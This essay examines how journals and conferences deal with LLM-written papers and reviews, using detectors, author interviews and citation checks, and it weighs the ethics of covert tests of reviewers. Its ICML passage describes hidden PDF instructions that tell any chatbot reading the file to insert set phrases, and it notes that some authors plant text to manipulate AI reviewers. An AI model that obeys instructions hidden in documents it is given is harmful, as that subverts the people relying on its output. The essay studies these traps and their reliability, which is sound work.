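Only one paper's author answered every question. For three papers, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with the details. Three other papers each had a sole author, who could not answer the basic questions and couldn't say that a colleague had handled the difficult parts. Two of these three seemed to understand almost nothing in their own papers, and the other could not find where the text supported several key results. Two authors who had failed the basic questions later emailed answers,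 which Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, rated "100% AI".

The author who answered every question had made a serious mistake in one of the paper's main conclusions, and admitted it when Shah pointed it out. TMLR rejected all ten papers but invited this author to resubmit after correcting the error or narrowing the claim. An author can therefore understand a paper and still get something wrong in it, though this understanding makes the mistakes easier to discuss.

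The trial gives some support to TMLR's desk rejections, since none of the seven conversations saved a paper from rejection. But Shah chose the papers, questioned the authors and made the decisions, all while knowing that the papers were headed for rejection. With only seven papers, the trial also can't rule out that as many as 41% of desk rejections were mistakes.

We can't estimate from this result how many TMLR authors fail to understand their papers, because an editor had already marked all of these for rejection. Desk-rejected papers make up 53% of submissions. If three in seven of them have authors who don't understand them, those papers would be about 23% of all submissions. Nobody interviewed authors from the remaining 47%. The overall rate would be 23% if all of them understood their work and 70% if none did. The three-in-seven rate is also uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from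 10% to 82%, and the authors who never spoke to Shah may have avoided the conversation because they didn't understand their papers.

Shah also had no control group of authors known to have done the work, and even they can forget details or freeze when an editor questions them. An experiment by Shah and three colleagues suggests how often this might happen. They built greCAPTCHA, an automated exam that generates questions about a given paper, and tested 31 researchers on their own paper and on one they didn't know. In a randomly chosen pair of exams, one of each kind, the exam on the researcher's own paper would have the higher score about 90% of the time. One participant had asked an AI model to explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand, but still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

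That is good enough for comparing groups, but a journal has to decide about individuals. At best, the exam misjudged about 20% of people, so one genuine author in five might look like an impostor. Some participants pointed out that a co-author had written the part they were asked about, and others worried that the exam rewarded fast typing and fluent English. Shah had spent 20 to 25 hours on the eight papers whose authors agreed to meet, which explains the appeal of automation. From January 2027, TMLR will ask authors to take a greCAPTCHA interview for some submissions before the papers can go to reviewers, according to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026).

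### A detector at NeurIPS

NeurIPS checked the text of submissions rather than their authors. For its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, the chairs required people to write the final text themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. They then ran all the submissions, about 968, through Pangram, an AI-text detector (NeurIPS, 2026).

Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those where the probability is above 75%. A paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a score of 100% does not mean that AI wrote every word. The chairs were surprised to find that 28.2% of submissions scored 100%. Since a few AI-written sentences might be enough to flag a large window, they switched to windows of about 100 words, and the share scoring 100% fell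 to about 2%. They then sorted the papers as follows:

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None required | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | Author had several solo papers, or a co-author had another desk rejection | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

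The 178 rejected papers were 18.4% of submissions, and their authors had no ordinary right of appeal. For the other 123 papers (12.7%), authors had until June 15 to supply a version history showing that they had developed the paper's substance before any AI editing and that people had checked the text afterwards.

The chairs tested Pangram in three ways. As a control, they ran it on 159 papers from before ChatGPT existed, all from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing. It flagged fewer than half of the windows in each paper. They also had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite ten human-written passages. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits but flagged the clearly forbidden uses, such as writing a passage from a one-sentence plan. They then had ChatGPT write ten complete papers. With the smaller windows, all ten scored at least 70% but only seven reached 90%,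 so the chairs' thresholds probably let some AI-written papers through.

### How many human authors did it accuse?

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written papers that it wrongly flags. The number of authors it wrongs depends on that rate and on how many of the 968 papers people actually wrote:

| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged if people wrote all 968 | If people wrote half of them |
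|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 2 | about 1 |
| 1% | about 10 | about 5 |
| 5% | about 48 | about 24 |

The chairs flagged 301 papers in all. If the detector's false-positive rate were 0.2%, hardly any of those flags would be mistakes, while at 5% as many as 16% could be. The chairs cited audits that put Pangram's rate below 0.1%. Their own control is strong evidence against a 5% rate, because a detector that bad would have only about a 0.03% chance of clearing all 159 FAccT papers. But a detector with a 1% rate would clear them all about 20% of the time, so judging by the control alone, 10 wrongful accusations are quite possible.

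The FAccT control also gives no evidence about papers that people wrote and then polished with an LLM, as the rules allowed. For those papers, the chairs' only evidence was their ten passages, and zero errors in ten is compatible with an error rate of up to 31%.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) have much more data in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, though on reviews rather than papers. They had LLMs correct the grammar and improve the flow of reviews that people had written before ChatGPT. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the harder set of polished reviews as AI-generated, but none of the originals. The rate ranged from 0.5% for reviews polished by GPT-5 to 5.5% for those polished by Qwen-3. The NeurIPS chairs used a successor to GPT-5 for their ten passages, so they may have given Pangram an easy test.

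Saha and colleagues warn against applying the 3.1% to whole papers. Most of their reviews fit into a single window, while a paper has many, and the chairs acted only when at least half of a paper's windows were flagged. If Pangram's mistakes were independent across windows, a polished paper would practically never reach that level by accident. But they might not be, because a writing style that is wrongly flagged on one page may well be wrongly flagged on the next. In the worst case, the rate for polished papers would be close to the rate for single windows, and 3.1% of 968 papers is 30. Nobody seems to have measured how correlated the mistakes are.

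The same problem affects the 79 papers in the table's second row. The chairs treated another desk rejection as extra evidence against an author. But if that earlier rejection was also based on Pangram, and Pangram tends to misclassify that author's writing, the rejection adds much less evidence.

The chairs admitted that they often couldn't distinguish people who had used AI responsibly from those who had broken the rules. They argued that authors who use AI heavily should do the work of proving what they did, because otherwise reviewers would have to. I find this reasonable for the 123 papers whose authors could answer, but less reasonable for the 178 whose authors could not.

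Relying on authors' own declarations would have been worse. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes three requests in two months to review papers that seemed largely or substantially AI-generated. All three came from reputable journals that required authors to disclose AI use, but each disclosure was missing or incomplete. Munger was judging by eye and could be wrong about a particular paper. When Munger raised the matter, the editors said they would not act on it.

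### References to papers that don't exist

An invented reference is better evidence than a detector's score, because anyone can look for the work it cites. GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells detection software, searched for such references in 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 examples from 53 papers, about 1.1% of those searched.

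Some of the false references were absurd. One paper cited "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another cited "Firstname Lastname and Others". Several gave an identification number that ended in "XXXX". More convincing ones attached a real title to the wrong authors or credited real authors with something they never wrote. GPTZero's program looks up each reference on the web and in academic databases, and a member of staff then checks any it cannot find.

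*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of the same 100 references, reports that three to five reviewers had read each of these papers. NeurIPS had also told its reviewers that year to flag hallucinations. These acceptances fit the habit of assuming that the works in a reference list exist. The findings don't give a false acceptance rate, though, because GPTZero looked only at accepted papers, and reviewers may have rejected many others with the same fault.

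In a statement quoted by Goldman (2026) in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, the NeurIPS board replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given an LLM a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the entry. That is a fair explanation for a real title with a garbled author list, but it is less convincing for a paper about uncertainty in language models that accounts for at least 13 of the 100, since readers can't follow up much of its background.

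Invented references are becoming more common elsewhere too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent meeting. In biomedicine, a Columbia University study cited by 机器之心 found that the share of papers in the PubMed Central database with at least one invented reference rose from about 4 in 10,000 in 2023 to about 57 in 10,000 in early 2026.

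These counts depend on how carefully the references are checked. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, which had reported that 17% of references in AI survey papers were fabricated. Rechecking 50 surveys using their source files lowered the figure to about 0.14%. The original method of extracting and classifying references had produced nearly all the apparent fakes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, began with 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 after conservative checking by hand.

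When ICLR checked its 2026 submissions, its software also often flagged genuine references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore looked at every paper with a flagged reference. The program chairs rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references, and authors could appeal. ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers in all and said that invented references partly explained the high number. The reviewing system for ACL's conferences also combines software with human checks. Reiter (2026), in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, reports that the system may penalize the authors' other submissions as well.

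### Did AI write a fifth of ICLR's reviews?

ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone can run an AI detector on them. The makers of Pangram, one such detector, did this in November 2025 after a researcher offered a bounty for the analysis. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated, and that more than half showed some AI involvement. As a control, Emi ran the same model on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated.

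The control makes it very unlikely that people wrote many of the 15,899 reviews without any help. Saha and colleagues object to the word "fully". In one of their tests, an LLM expanded the main points of human reviews to about four times their length. Pangram labelled 92.6% of the resulting reviews simply "AI", although a person had made each assessment. A reviewer who read the paper, made notes and had a chatbot write them up would therefore probably count towards the 21%.

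Light polishing can't explain much of the figure. Even if every reviewer had written their own review and then had an LLM polish it carefully, an error rate of 3.1% would produce only about 2,350 false labels, 15% of Pangram's total. Careless polishing could explain more, because Pangram labelled about 20% of reviews "AI" when LLMs added new content to reviews they were supposed to tidy up. LLMs probably wrote most of the words in a large number of ICLR reviews, but we don't know how many of the reviewers had formed their own opinion.

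Emi suspects that many had not, because reviews with more AI text had higher scores. Emi argues that the scores should have been the same if reviewers were using AI only to phrase their own views. This evidence is suggestive and fits the generous scores that older LLMs gave in Alharbi's test. But reviewers who are short of time might be both more lenient and more inclined to use a chatbot.

ICLR let reviewers, like authors, use LLMs if they disclosed it, so the 21% isn't a count of broken rules either. The conference did not adopt Pangram's figure or publish its own. It ran two detectors on all of the more than 75,000 reviews and emailed the area chair whenever both classified a review as entirely LLM-generated. The area chairs then took this into account when judging the review's quality. In an earlier post, ICLR had said that it would use detectors to decide which reviews and papers needed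 a closer look, and would rely on people to identify the actual problems. This is a sensible use of a fallible detector, because a false alarm takes up some of an area chair's time but doesn't by itself harm the reviewer.

### Instructions that only a chatbot would read

In 2026, ICML instead had reviewers work under one of two policies. Policy A banned LLMs, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. ICML's *LLM Policy* describes this as an attempt to balance reviewers' habits against the wishes of authors who don't want their work fed to LLMs. Reviewers who strongly preferred Policy B did not have to work under Policy A.

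The organisers then hid text in the PDF of every submission. People reading the page would not see it, but it instructed any chatbot given the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a Policy A review, someone checked that the reviewer wasn't merely reporting the hidden text.

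Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they caught 506 reviewers who had used an LLM for a total of 795 reviews after agreeing not to. ICML deleted those reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 51 had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews. ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the person who had to review in exchange for each paper's consideration had broken the rule.

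ICML rejected the papers because their authors had used AI to review other people's papers. It was not judging how they had written their own. News reports sometimes blurred this distinction. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* opens by saying, accurately, that the conference rejected papers after revealing that their authors had used AI.

The method is much less likely than a detector to accuse an honest reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one wrongful flag among all the Policy A reviews at 1 in 10,000. Saha and colleagues calculate that a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 75 human-written reviews at a conference the size of NeurIPS.

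This method misses many offenders. In trials most LLMs obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the text or reword the output, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. It mainly catches people who give a chatbot the PDF and paste in the answer. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at ICML, and the share among Policy A reviews must have been higher, since the organisers took no action on the others. ICML and ICLR had different rules and their methods detect different things, so comparing this 1% with ICLR's 21% doesn't show that ICML's reviewers were more honest.

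NeurIPS adopted hidden instructions later in 2026, and some reviewers were angry when they found them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who wrote that "a trap that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, said the method was poor and blamed reviewers for wider failings of the system. Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from a chatbot.

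Whether a conference may deceive its reviewers like this is partly a question about consent, but Auer's experience shows that the deception can also lead reviewers to penalize authors unfairly. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word files for reviewing, which can make the hidden text visible. Auer found it in one paper, assumed that the authors were trying to manipulate AI reviewers, as some authors have done, and recommended rejection. Auer withdrew the objection after seeing similar text in a second paper, but a reviewer who noticed it only once might not have. The NeurIPS organisers said they were telling reviewers who asked not to penalize the papers, but that doesn't help authors whose reviewers never ask.

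It is also unclear whether the NeurIPS version is as reliable as ICML's. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing. The Transmitter reports that one of its phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write without help. ICML's low error rate depended on drawing unusual combinations of phrases at random for each paper. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases throughout, it would need other evidence before accusing anyone. Its organisers declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

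## Is it right to test reviewers without their consent?

ICML's reviewers had at least agreed to a rule about LLMs before the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs they were reviewing, but reviewers who receive a fake paper have usually agreed to nothing. Most of them are unpaid, a report can take a couple of hours, and their mistakes may end up in a newspaper. In most research on people, the investigator explains the study and asks for consent beforehand. But a reviewer who knows which paper is the test will look for the trick, so the investigator learns very little about ordinary reviewing. So anyone who tests reviewers secretly has to argue that the results are worth the deception, and that a more open design would not have produced them.

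### What American rules allow

In the United States, federal regulations called the Common Rule cover government-funded research on human subjects, and many universities apply similar standards to their other research. Researchers normally need the subjects' informed consent, but an institutional review board (IRB) can waive it if the study meets certain conditions. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. It must be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Researchers may use private information that identifies people only if the study would be impracticable without it. Whenever appropriate, they must also give the subjects relevant information afterwards, which in a deceptive study means telling them that they were deceived and why (debriefing).

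A well-run audit could probably meet the standard of minimal risk. Reading bad papers is a normal part of reviewing, and few IRBs would worry much about the loss of two hours. Embarrassment is a bigger risk. An investigator can report how many reviewers missed an error without naming anyone, but hoaxers generally name the journal, and at a small journal that identifies the editor. A hoax could therefore pose more than minimal risk even if it used the same fake paper as an audit.

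It is harder to show that getting consent would be impracticable, because inconvenience is not enough. In Godlee's study at the *BMJ*, reviewers who knew they were being studied did no better than those who didn't, so anyone who wants to test a reputable journal in secret should explain why a general warning would spoil the results. This is easier to explain for a journal that only pretends to review papers, since a warning would give the editor time to find reviewers.

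Debriefing takes little effort, and a magazine article revealing a hoax is a poor substitute for writing to the people involved. Reviewers who recommended rejection deserve a letter too, although the public is least likely to hear about them. A debriefing can also let people withdraw their reviews from the data. This could skew the results, because reviewers who missed the error have more reason to withdraw, so the investigator should report how many people withdrew.

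### Portland State's case against Boghossian

Peter Boghossian and his two co-authors did not seek an IRB's approval for the grievance studies project. Boghossian was the only one with a university post, so he was the only one whose employer could discipline him for this. Portland State University opened a misconduct inquiry on the grounds that he had done research on human subjects, the editors and reviewers, without approval. It also considered a charge of fabricating data. The university found that he had broken its rules on human subjects, and in 2019 it barred him from such research.

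Several famous academics, including Steven Pinker, Daniel Dennett and Richard Dawkins, wrote in support of Boghossian. Dawkins compared him to a novelist and pointed out that George Orwell's *Animal Farm* is full of falsehoods about what animals can say. The comparison partly answers the charge of fabrication, because Boghossian and his co-authors always intended to admit that they had invented their data. It answers the charge about consent less convincingly, because Orwell's publisher knew that *Animal Farm* was fiction and Orwell was not studying how the publisher would react.

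The psychologist Jonathan Haidt called the inquiry "a profound moral error" and described Boghossian and his co-authors as whistleblowers. A whistleblower usually reveals wrongdoing that would have happened anyway, whereas these authors exposed acceptances that they had brought about by submitting hoax papers. Still, the reviewers' comments were genuine, and journals normally keep such comments confidential, so outsiders have few other ways to find out whether reviewers are asking authors for more political bias.

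Other defenders called the project journalism. The Common Rule's definition of research now excludes journalism that focuses on the specific people it collects information about, and reporters do not seek IRB approval before going undercover. This is a good defense for Bohannon, who is a journalist. It is weaker for Boghossian because he and his co-authors had presented their work as "reflexive ethnography". Reilly (2021), in *Airing Grievances*, finds it unsurprising that critics then judged the project by the standards of research.

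Whether the project is called journalism or ethnography should not matter very much, because reviewers lose the same two hours either way. An IRB might well have approved a version that kept the journals anonymous, withdrew each paper on acceptance and debriefed the reviewers, though that version would have attracted far less publicity.

### Flawed patches for Linux

One of the most thorough public arguments about covert testing concerned Linux, a free operating system. Its maintainers decide which proposed changes, or patches, to accept, much as editors and reviewers decide on papers. Many companies pay people to work on Linux, but some maintainers review patches in their spare time. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent the maintainers three patches that appeared to fix minor problems but would have introduced new bugs. They called these patches "hypocrite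 commits" and wanted to see whether the maintainers would notice the bugs. None of the patches got into Linux.

Wu and Lu submitted a paper about this to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Its program committee later described what happened in a statement, IEEE S&P (2021). Four reviewers rated the paper highly enough to put it in the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. After the conference accepted the paper, the authors posted the abstract on Twitter and other researchers complained. The chairs asked the authors to consult their university's IRB only after these complaints. The committee admitted that this was a mistake, because researchers should get an IRB's decision before they start an experiment.

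The IRB decided that the study was not human-subjects research, so it had no reason to consider whether the researchers needed a waiver. The conference committee later concluded that the researchers had given the IRB too little detail. Lu's website instead said that "IRB exempt was issued" (Edge, 2021, *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*). Exempt research does involve human subjects, but it falls into categories that are free of most federal requirements. Even then, a university may require researchers to ask the IRB for a formal exemption, as Virginia Commonwealth University does, according to its *IRB Mythbusters*.

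The IRB had some reason to decide that Wu and Lu's study did not involve human subjects, since they were studying a process for checking code, but their evidence was how particular people replied to the patches. When the Linux community asked to see the three flawed patches, the researchers first asked the maintainers who had replied for their consent, because publication would identify them, according to the researchers' apology, *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, 2021). If the maintainers needed that protection, it is hard to see why they were not human subjects.

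The ban on the University of Minnesota came eight months after the experiment and was over different patches. In April 2021 Aditya Pakki, a member of the same research group, sent in a faulty patch and said it was based on the output of a new program for finding bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, thought it was a continuation of the experiment. He banned the university from contributing and prepared to remove 190 of its earlier patches, with 68 more to check by hand. The university later said in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) that Pakki's group had sent the April patches in good faith, though they were poor.

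Checking the university's old patches took 85 developers, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). That was probably far more work than reading three bad patches, and they did it because the experiment had made honest mistakes look like attacks. Another developer, Guenter Roeck, told Lu that the affair had made him much less willing to accept minor fixes from people he didn't know. If others felt the same way, the experiment made it harder for honest newcomers who had nothing to do with it to get their fixes accepted.

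The study also produced very little knowledge. The conference committee examined the patches and found that maintainers had rejected the flawed ones for various reasons, not necessarily because of the bugs. It also found the paper's account partly misleading, though the paper had got past four reviewers. Even taken at face value, zero acceptances in three attempts is compatible with an acceptance rate as high as 71%. The committee thought that an experiment on a simulated software project would have been at least as informative and much less likely to cause harm. The authors withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

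People at the university disagreed with the maintainers about who should have stopped the study. Michael Oakes, its incoming head of research, accepted that the researchers should have asked permission, but thought that oversight of computer science belonged with the department and not the IRB. Kroah-Hartman complained about being "researched on" and finding out afterwards. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) reports both views. The conference planned that, starting in 2022, its own ethics committee would examine any paper that authors or reviewers had flagged, even if an IRB had approved the research.

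### Is secrecy ever necessary?

Lu's letter explains that the researchers had not asked the maintainers because they would then have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". This is a good reason to hide which patches are tests, but not to hide the whole study from everyone. The researchers could have asked a few of the project's leaders to agree to the test and keep it from everyone else.

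One LWN reader compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that companies send their staff to see who clicks. Another replied that a senior manager approves those emails, and that employees have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of their jobs. Journals could copy part of this arrangement by telling people, when they agree to review, that they may occasionally receive a test paper.

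A publisher that sells acceptance is likely to refuse a test, so a strict consent rule would protect the worst journals most. Readers who rely on those journals, including doctors and patients, have an interest in knowing how they operate. Some journals closed after Bohannon's investigation, which would have been very unlikely if the test had been announced. This argument justifies deceiving publishers when there is good reason to suspect them. It is a much weaker justification for deceiving reviewers at a journal like *Hypatia*, which might have agreed to a test if asked.

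Giacomo Tesio, who replied to Lu's letter, went further and called the Linux experiment "noble and brave". He hoped for more such tests, done without anybody's knowledge, because people who knew about a test would prevent it from exposing failures. Willy Tarreau, a developer, answered that everyone already knew Linux needed more reviewers, and that Tesio was welcome to become one. He compared the test to taking away a one-legged person's crutches and laughing when they fall.

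Tarreau's objection is strong when a test only confirms that busy people miss things, but weaker when the test measures how much they miss or what would help them. The *BMJ*'s experiments, for example, showed that a short training course did reviewers little lasting good, so reviewers can be spared the time it takes.

The amount of labour a test wastes depends on its size. Shah's planted-error experiment used 79 reviews. If each took two hours, about what *BMJ* reviewers spent, the reviewers worked for roughly 160 hours in total. If NeurIPS gives each of its 21,575 papers four two-hour reviews, its reviewers work for more than 170,000 hours a year, so one such experiment would add less than 0.1%. The burden is heavier at a small journal, or if many groups run tests at once.

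The grievance studies hoaxers asked more of each reviewer because they kept revising. Reilly notes that 11 of their manuscripts drew 97 suggestions for further reading. The editor of *Sex Roles* sent the paper about Hooters to three established experts and accepted it only after three rounds of revision. Much of this feedback was patient teaching by people who thought they were helping a colleague. Exploiting their kindness seems worse than wasting the same amount of their time on bad papers they could dismiss after a page.

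Critics also accused the hoaxers of singling out fields they disliked for political reasons. Suspicion is a good reason to test a field, and other kinds of inspectors also start with the places they suspect. But it is unfair to make one field suffer for faults that its neighbours may share. Testing those neighbouring fields as a control would address both this ethical objection and the scientific one.

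Deception might also damage the trust that review depends on. Karen Staller, who co-edits a social work journal, feared that reviewers would start to presume "deception, fraud, and untruthfulness" in every submission. Roeck's reaction makes this fear believable. But reviewers now see so many papers with invented references and machine-written text that a few test papers would probably add little to their suspicion.

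### Reilly on why people disagreed

Reilly analyzed 35 responses to the grievance studies hoax that academics published in the six months after it was exposed. He used the idea of "boundary work", which the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced to describe how scientists separate real science from imitations of it. Professions also do boundary work when they decide what counts as proper conduct and who belongs.

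In Reilly's reading, both sides were drawing boundaries around genuine scholarship. Supporters of the hoax excluded the targeted fields and, in some cases, wanted universities or governments to stop funding them. Many critics instead excluded the hoaxers, calling them outsiders to the subject who had committed fraud. Editors defended peer review but admitted its weaknesses, and the academics who commented proposed fixes such as public review, better training and ethical declarations by authors.

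This helps explain why opinions about the ethics of the hoax tended to follow opinions about its targets, as Hilgartner suspected they had in the Sokal affair. But people with an interest in the outcome can still make sound objections. An editor with a reputation to protect, for example, may be right that the hoaxers wasted reviewers' time. Reilly's sample also includes only people who chose to comment in public, so it does not show what most reviewers thought.

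### A fake disease and its bystanders

The conditions for waiving consent protect a study's subjects, but a fake paper can also harm people outside the study. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students how LLMs pick up information, so she and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about bixonimania.

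No careful reader could have mistaken Osmanovic Thunström's made-up paper for real research. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes the clues she left in it. The lead author's name meant "the Lying Loser" and his university did not exist. The text included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and a statement that the entire paper was made up.

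Chatbots soon repeated the claims anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), went online only on May 6, so the April answers cannot have come from it. They may have come from the blog posts alone. The danger to patients was limited, at least in Osmanovic Thunström's own trials, because a chatbot given only the symptoms first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies.

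The fake also reached a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2024 *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. It cited one of the preprints and mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the disease look more credible to chatbots. *Cureus* retracted the study in March 2026. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra were at fault for citing a paper they had evidently not read, but the patients had done nothing wrong, and the study they took part in now has little value as evidence.

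Osmanovic Thunström says she and her team consulted doctors and patients about how to keep the experiment from doing harm. They could have reduced the risk further by setting an early date for taking the preprints down. They had their main result within weeks, but the server did not withdraw the second preprint until April 2026, almost two years after posting it. Leaving it up showed that a journal would cite it, but that citation was also the kind of harm they were trying to avoid. Withdrawal might not have removed the condition's name from data that AI companies had already collected, so choosing one no patient could think they had would have been safer still.

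An investigator can avoid most of this by withdrawing the paper as soon as the editor accepts it, as Epstein did. By then the investigator has observed the editor's decision, and loses only the chance to see whether readers would have spotted the fake.

### Who should know about the test?

An investigator can keep a test secret from everyone, tell only the people who run the venue, or warn all the reviewers and let them opt out:

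| Arrangement | Cost in measurement | Cost to the people tested |
|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | Nobody is on guard, but the investigator sees only what the venue sends back | Nobody has agreed, and nobody at the venue can stop the fake from being published |
| Consent from the venue alone | Only willing venues take part | Reviewers are still deceived, but someone at the venue can limit the harm |
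| Notice to reviewers, with an opt-out | Reviewers may be more careful, and those who leave may differ from those who stay | Reviewers give up some time but know that they may be tested |

A test can measure peer review better if the venue knows about it. With the venue's help, which Shah's team had, an investigator can assign reviewers at random, give some of them a clean copy, and read every report. But venues that agree to a test are probably more confident of passing it than those that refuse, so the results may not apply to the others.

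A venue also probably cannot consent on its reviewers' behalf. A company can point to its employees' contracts, but a journal usually has no such agreement with its volunteers. The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* now requires the "explicit agreement" of each developer whom researchers want to experiment on, which rules out consent by the community on a member's behalf. Asking each person shows them the most respect, but it probably makes some useful studies impossible, because the people who volunteer for a test of carefulness may well be the careful ones.

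Notifying reviewers and letting them opt out, as in the AI Scientist test, is a reasonable compromise. Its effect on the results depends mainly on how many opt out. Suppose 30% of reviewers opt out and 30% of those who stay catch a planted error. The true rate for all reviewers could be anywhere from 21%, if none of those who opted out would have caught it, to 51%, if all of them would have. If only 5% opt out, the range shrinks to between about 29% and 34%. Investigators who use this arrangement should therefore report how many reviewers opted out.

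Reviewers' suspicion is easier to deal with. A journal could tell its reviewers once a year that a few of the papers they receive may be tests, and then send very few. Hardly anyone will stay on guard for a year. If the notice did make reviewers more careful for that long, it would improve the journal's reviewing with very little effort.

For reputable journals and conferences, the best arrangement is probably to get the venue's consent and give a general notice. Full secrecy is easier to defend for publishers suspected of selling acceptance, as long as the investigator withdraws the papers before they appear. But if only the reputable journals are warned, their better results might be due to the warning. For a fair comparison, an investigator would have to test both groups secretly and ask an IRB to waive consent for the reputable journals as well. The request would be reasonable if the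 investigator planned to report only totals for those journals and to debrief everyone who had reviewed a fake.

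## Which checks still work when papers are cheap to produce?

A fluent, correctly formatted paper used to suggest to an editor that the writer had done at least some work, because writing one usually took weeks and some knowledge of the field. Fluency and formatting were never reliable signs of quality, but the effort discouraged many people from submitting nonsense. An LLM can now produce the same prose in minutes for someone who knows nothing about the subject, while finding out whether the claims are true is still hard.

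### Why the same reviewers deter fewer fakes

Suppose an accepted paper is worth $1,000 to its author, and a journal accepts 5% of the unsound papers it receives (both figures are invented). Submitting a fake then brings in $50 on average. Hardly anyone would spend two weeks writing a fake for $50, but if an LLM can write one for $5, it pays to keep submitting them. Although the reviewers are as good as before, they would have to cut their false acceptance rate from 5% to below 0.5% to make faking unprofitable again.

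Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues that journals and conferences unintentionally relied on the effort of writing a paper as a rough filter. An author writes a paper once, but every reviewer and careful reader has to check it separately. Ma thinks most of that work goes into checking validity, meaning whether the evidence supports the claims. A reviewer can often get a first impression of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure. To judge its validity, they have to work out which result is supposed to support which claim, and the two may be many pages apart.

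Ma's remedy is a "blueprint", which authors would submit with the paper. It would list the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions separately and record which of them support or contradict each other, so that a reviewer could check one link at a time. Mathematicians already split long proofs this way to prepare them for checking by computer. The idea is sensible, but so far Ma has only a prototype. An LLM could fill in a blueprint for an invented experiment as easily as it writes the paper, so blueprints would make genuine papers easier to check without making fakes much harder to produce.

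Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem, partly because paper mills can keep using bad models and partly because someone still has to verify each paper. The second reason has weakened, since systems like AAAI's can now review papers quickly and cheaply. But an AI reviewer that reads only the paper cannot establish whether the experiment took place, and a person still has to decide which of its objections are right.

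### Checking references

Invented references are easy to prove, and in May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot remarks offering to make changes. After the ban, authors must get their papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them. Research Information reports that Thomas Dietterich, who explained the penalty, said such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That is a little strong, because someone who is careless with a bibliography can still do careful laboratory work, but such evidence is a fair reason not to spend a volunteer's time on the paper.

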